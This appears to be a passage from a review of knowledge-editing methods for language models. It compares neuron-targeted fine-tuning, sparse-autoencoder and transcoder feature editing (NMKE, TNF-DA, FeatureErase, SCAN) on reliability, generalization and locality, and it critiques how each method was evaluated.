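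One ablation scaled each neuron's change by its attribution score instead of freezing the unselected neurons. It did about as well as NMKE on reliability and generalization after 1,000 edits, but after 2,000 its reliability was 72% and its locality 19%. Freezing the unselected neurons therefore seems to help.

Changing the scoring method made little difference. Across three methods, reliability after 2,000 edits was 93% or 94%, generalization was 83% to 86%, and locality was 71% to 77%. This could mean that all three methods select the relevant neurons, or that many different selections would work.

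NMKE also edits neurons that the researchers found to be essential. When they zeroed the ten highest-scoring general neurons in Llama-2-7B, accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.2%, and the model produced meaningless output. A constrained change to a neuron's output vector is much milder than zeroing the neuron, but leaving these neurons alone might seem a safer way to protect general ability. All the tests of NMKE come from its developers, who did not compare it with FiNE.

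### Fine-tuning about 1% of the neurons

*Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents TNF-DA, a method that selects neurons by a version of causal tracing. It adds noise to the whole prompt, restores one neuron's activation at a time, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. It then fine-tunes only the top 1% of neurons, which would be about 3,000 in GPT2-XL.

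These neurons are often tied more to a relation than to a particular fact. In GPT-2 small, the two most common neurons for each relation were selected for about 99% of its facts on average. To protect other facts with the same relation, TNF-DA also trains on prompts that pair the relation with randomly chosen subjects, and penalizes any change in the model's predictions on those prompts.

On 2,000 CounterFact edits in GPT2-XL, TNF-DA scored 98.5% on edited prompts, 87.2% on reworded prompts and 79.4% on neighbouring subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 96.8%, 70.0% and 30.7%, and ROME scored 99.6%, 95.1% and 80.5%. TNF-DA made fine-tuning much more precise but did not beat ROME. Because TNF-DA changes both the trained neurons and the training data, the comparison with fine-tuning can't separate their effects. The comparison also leaves out the standard neuron edit, and the figures again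 come from the method's own developers.

### Are features better units than neurons?

Better training can't solve every problem if a single neuron takes part in many unrelated facts. Sparse autoencoder features are meant to separate these roles. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (ACL 2025), zeroing a fact's features in two Gemma-2 models lowered the probability of the correct answer much more than zeroing the fact's neurons did.

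The researchers also tested whether the units had a recognizable meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each unit's activations and correlated the predictions with the real ones. The average correlation was about 0.6 for features taken after the MLP layer and 0.13 to 0.18 for neurons.

Another test used sets of 2,591 ParaRel facts in which the share of facts from five chosen relations varied from zero to 100%. The features selected for those relations became steadily more active as the share rose. The neurons were active even when the set contained no facts from these relations, and their average activation hardly changed as the share rose from 60% to 100%. This suggests that features distinguish kinds of fact better than neurons do. The test doesn't show that a feature is specific to one fact, which editing single facts would require.

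The advantage also held for erasing private facts, where FeatureErase did better than clearing neurons' output vectors. It changed perplexity on general text by roughly 10%, compared with 30% for neuron clearing.

Neither method trains the change, so optimization can't explain the difference. FeatureErase uses the autoencoder to find which neurons a feature writes to most strongly, then sets weights belonging to those neurons to zero. The researchers attribute its precision partly to clearing single weights instead of whole output vectors. It is unclear from their formulas whether the method does this, because they use the same index for the feature and the row of the weight matrix, although there are far more features than rows. If the method clears whole output vectors, its success would support using features to choose neurons, but not abandoning neurons as the unit of editing.

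FeatureErase can only remove facts, and it requires an autoencoder trained on the model's MLP layers. The comparison comes from the researchers who proposed FeatureErase.

### Editing through transcoder features

A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few of the transcoder's features active at a time. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used publicly available transcoders to replace facts as well as remove them.

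SCAN first estimates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the old answer. It puts these direct effects in a matrix A and adds the indirect ones:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If one feature affects a second by 0.5, and the second affects the answer by 0.4, the first has an indirect effect of 0.2 on the answer. If it also has a direct effect of 0.1, its total effect is 0.3. SCAN drops features with small total effects and keeps those active at the subject's last token. It then trains their output vectors so that the model produces the new answer.

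SCAN leaves the original model's weights unchanged and stores the trained vectors. For each new prompt, it compares the prompt's features with those of every stored edit. The similarity is the number of shared features divided by the number in either set, so {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E} have a similarity of 3/5. If the similarity is above a threshold, SCAN adds the difference between the edited and original feature outputs to the model's running state.

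The researchers made 1,000 successive edits on each of three datasets. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality on CounterFact.

| Method | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 / 89 / 92 | 100 / 98 / 93 | 100 / 87 / 95 |
| AlphaEdit | 55 / 18 / 33 | 92 / 26 / 75 | 98 / 40 / 46 |
| MELO | 70 / 42 / 46 | 88 / 32 / 65 | 90 / 60 / 48 |
| GRACE | 100 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 1 / 100 | 100 / 1 / 100 |

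MELO and GRACE are closer comparisons for SCAN than AlphaEdit is, because they also store edits outside the original weights and apply them when a prompt matches. They find a match by comparing internal states, while SCAN compares features. The baselines do not include FiNE, NMKE or the standard neuron edit.

With SCAN, the model also maintained its scores on general benchmarks through 3,000 edits. This is partly by design, since the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt triggers no stored edit.

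Feature selection matters here mainly because it determines which prompts trigger the edit. When the researchers compared all the features in Qwen3-8B, an edited prompt was less similar to its own rewording (0.26 on average) than to a prompt about another subject (0.30). Many of the shared features represented general ideas such as "language". When they compared only the features active at the subject's last token, the similarities were 0.59 and 0.16. A similarity threshold of 0.25 then accepted 99% of the rewordings and excluded 93% of the prompts about other subjects.

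This is direct evidence that selection helps, but it raises the problem that Pan and colleagues found with ROME. A question about Ireland's language has the same subject as one about its capital, and the two may share enough features for the language question to trigger an edit to the capital. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects, so SCAN's high scores there don't rule this out.
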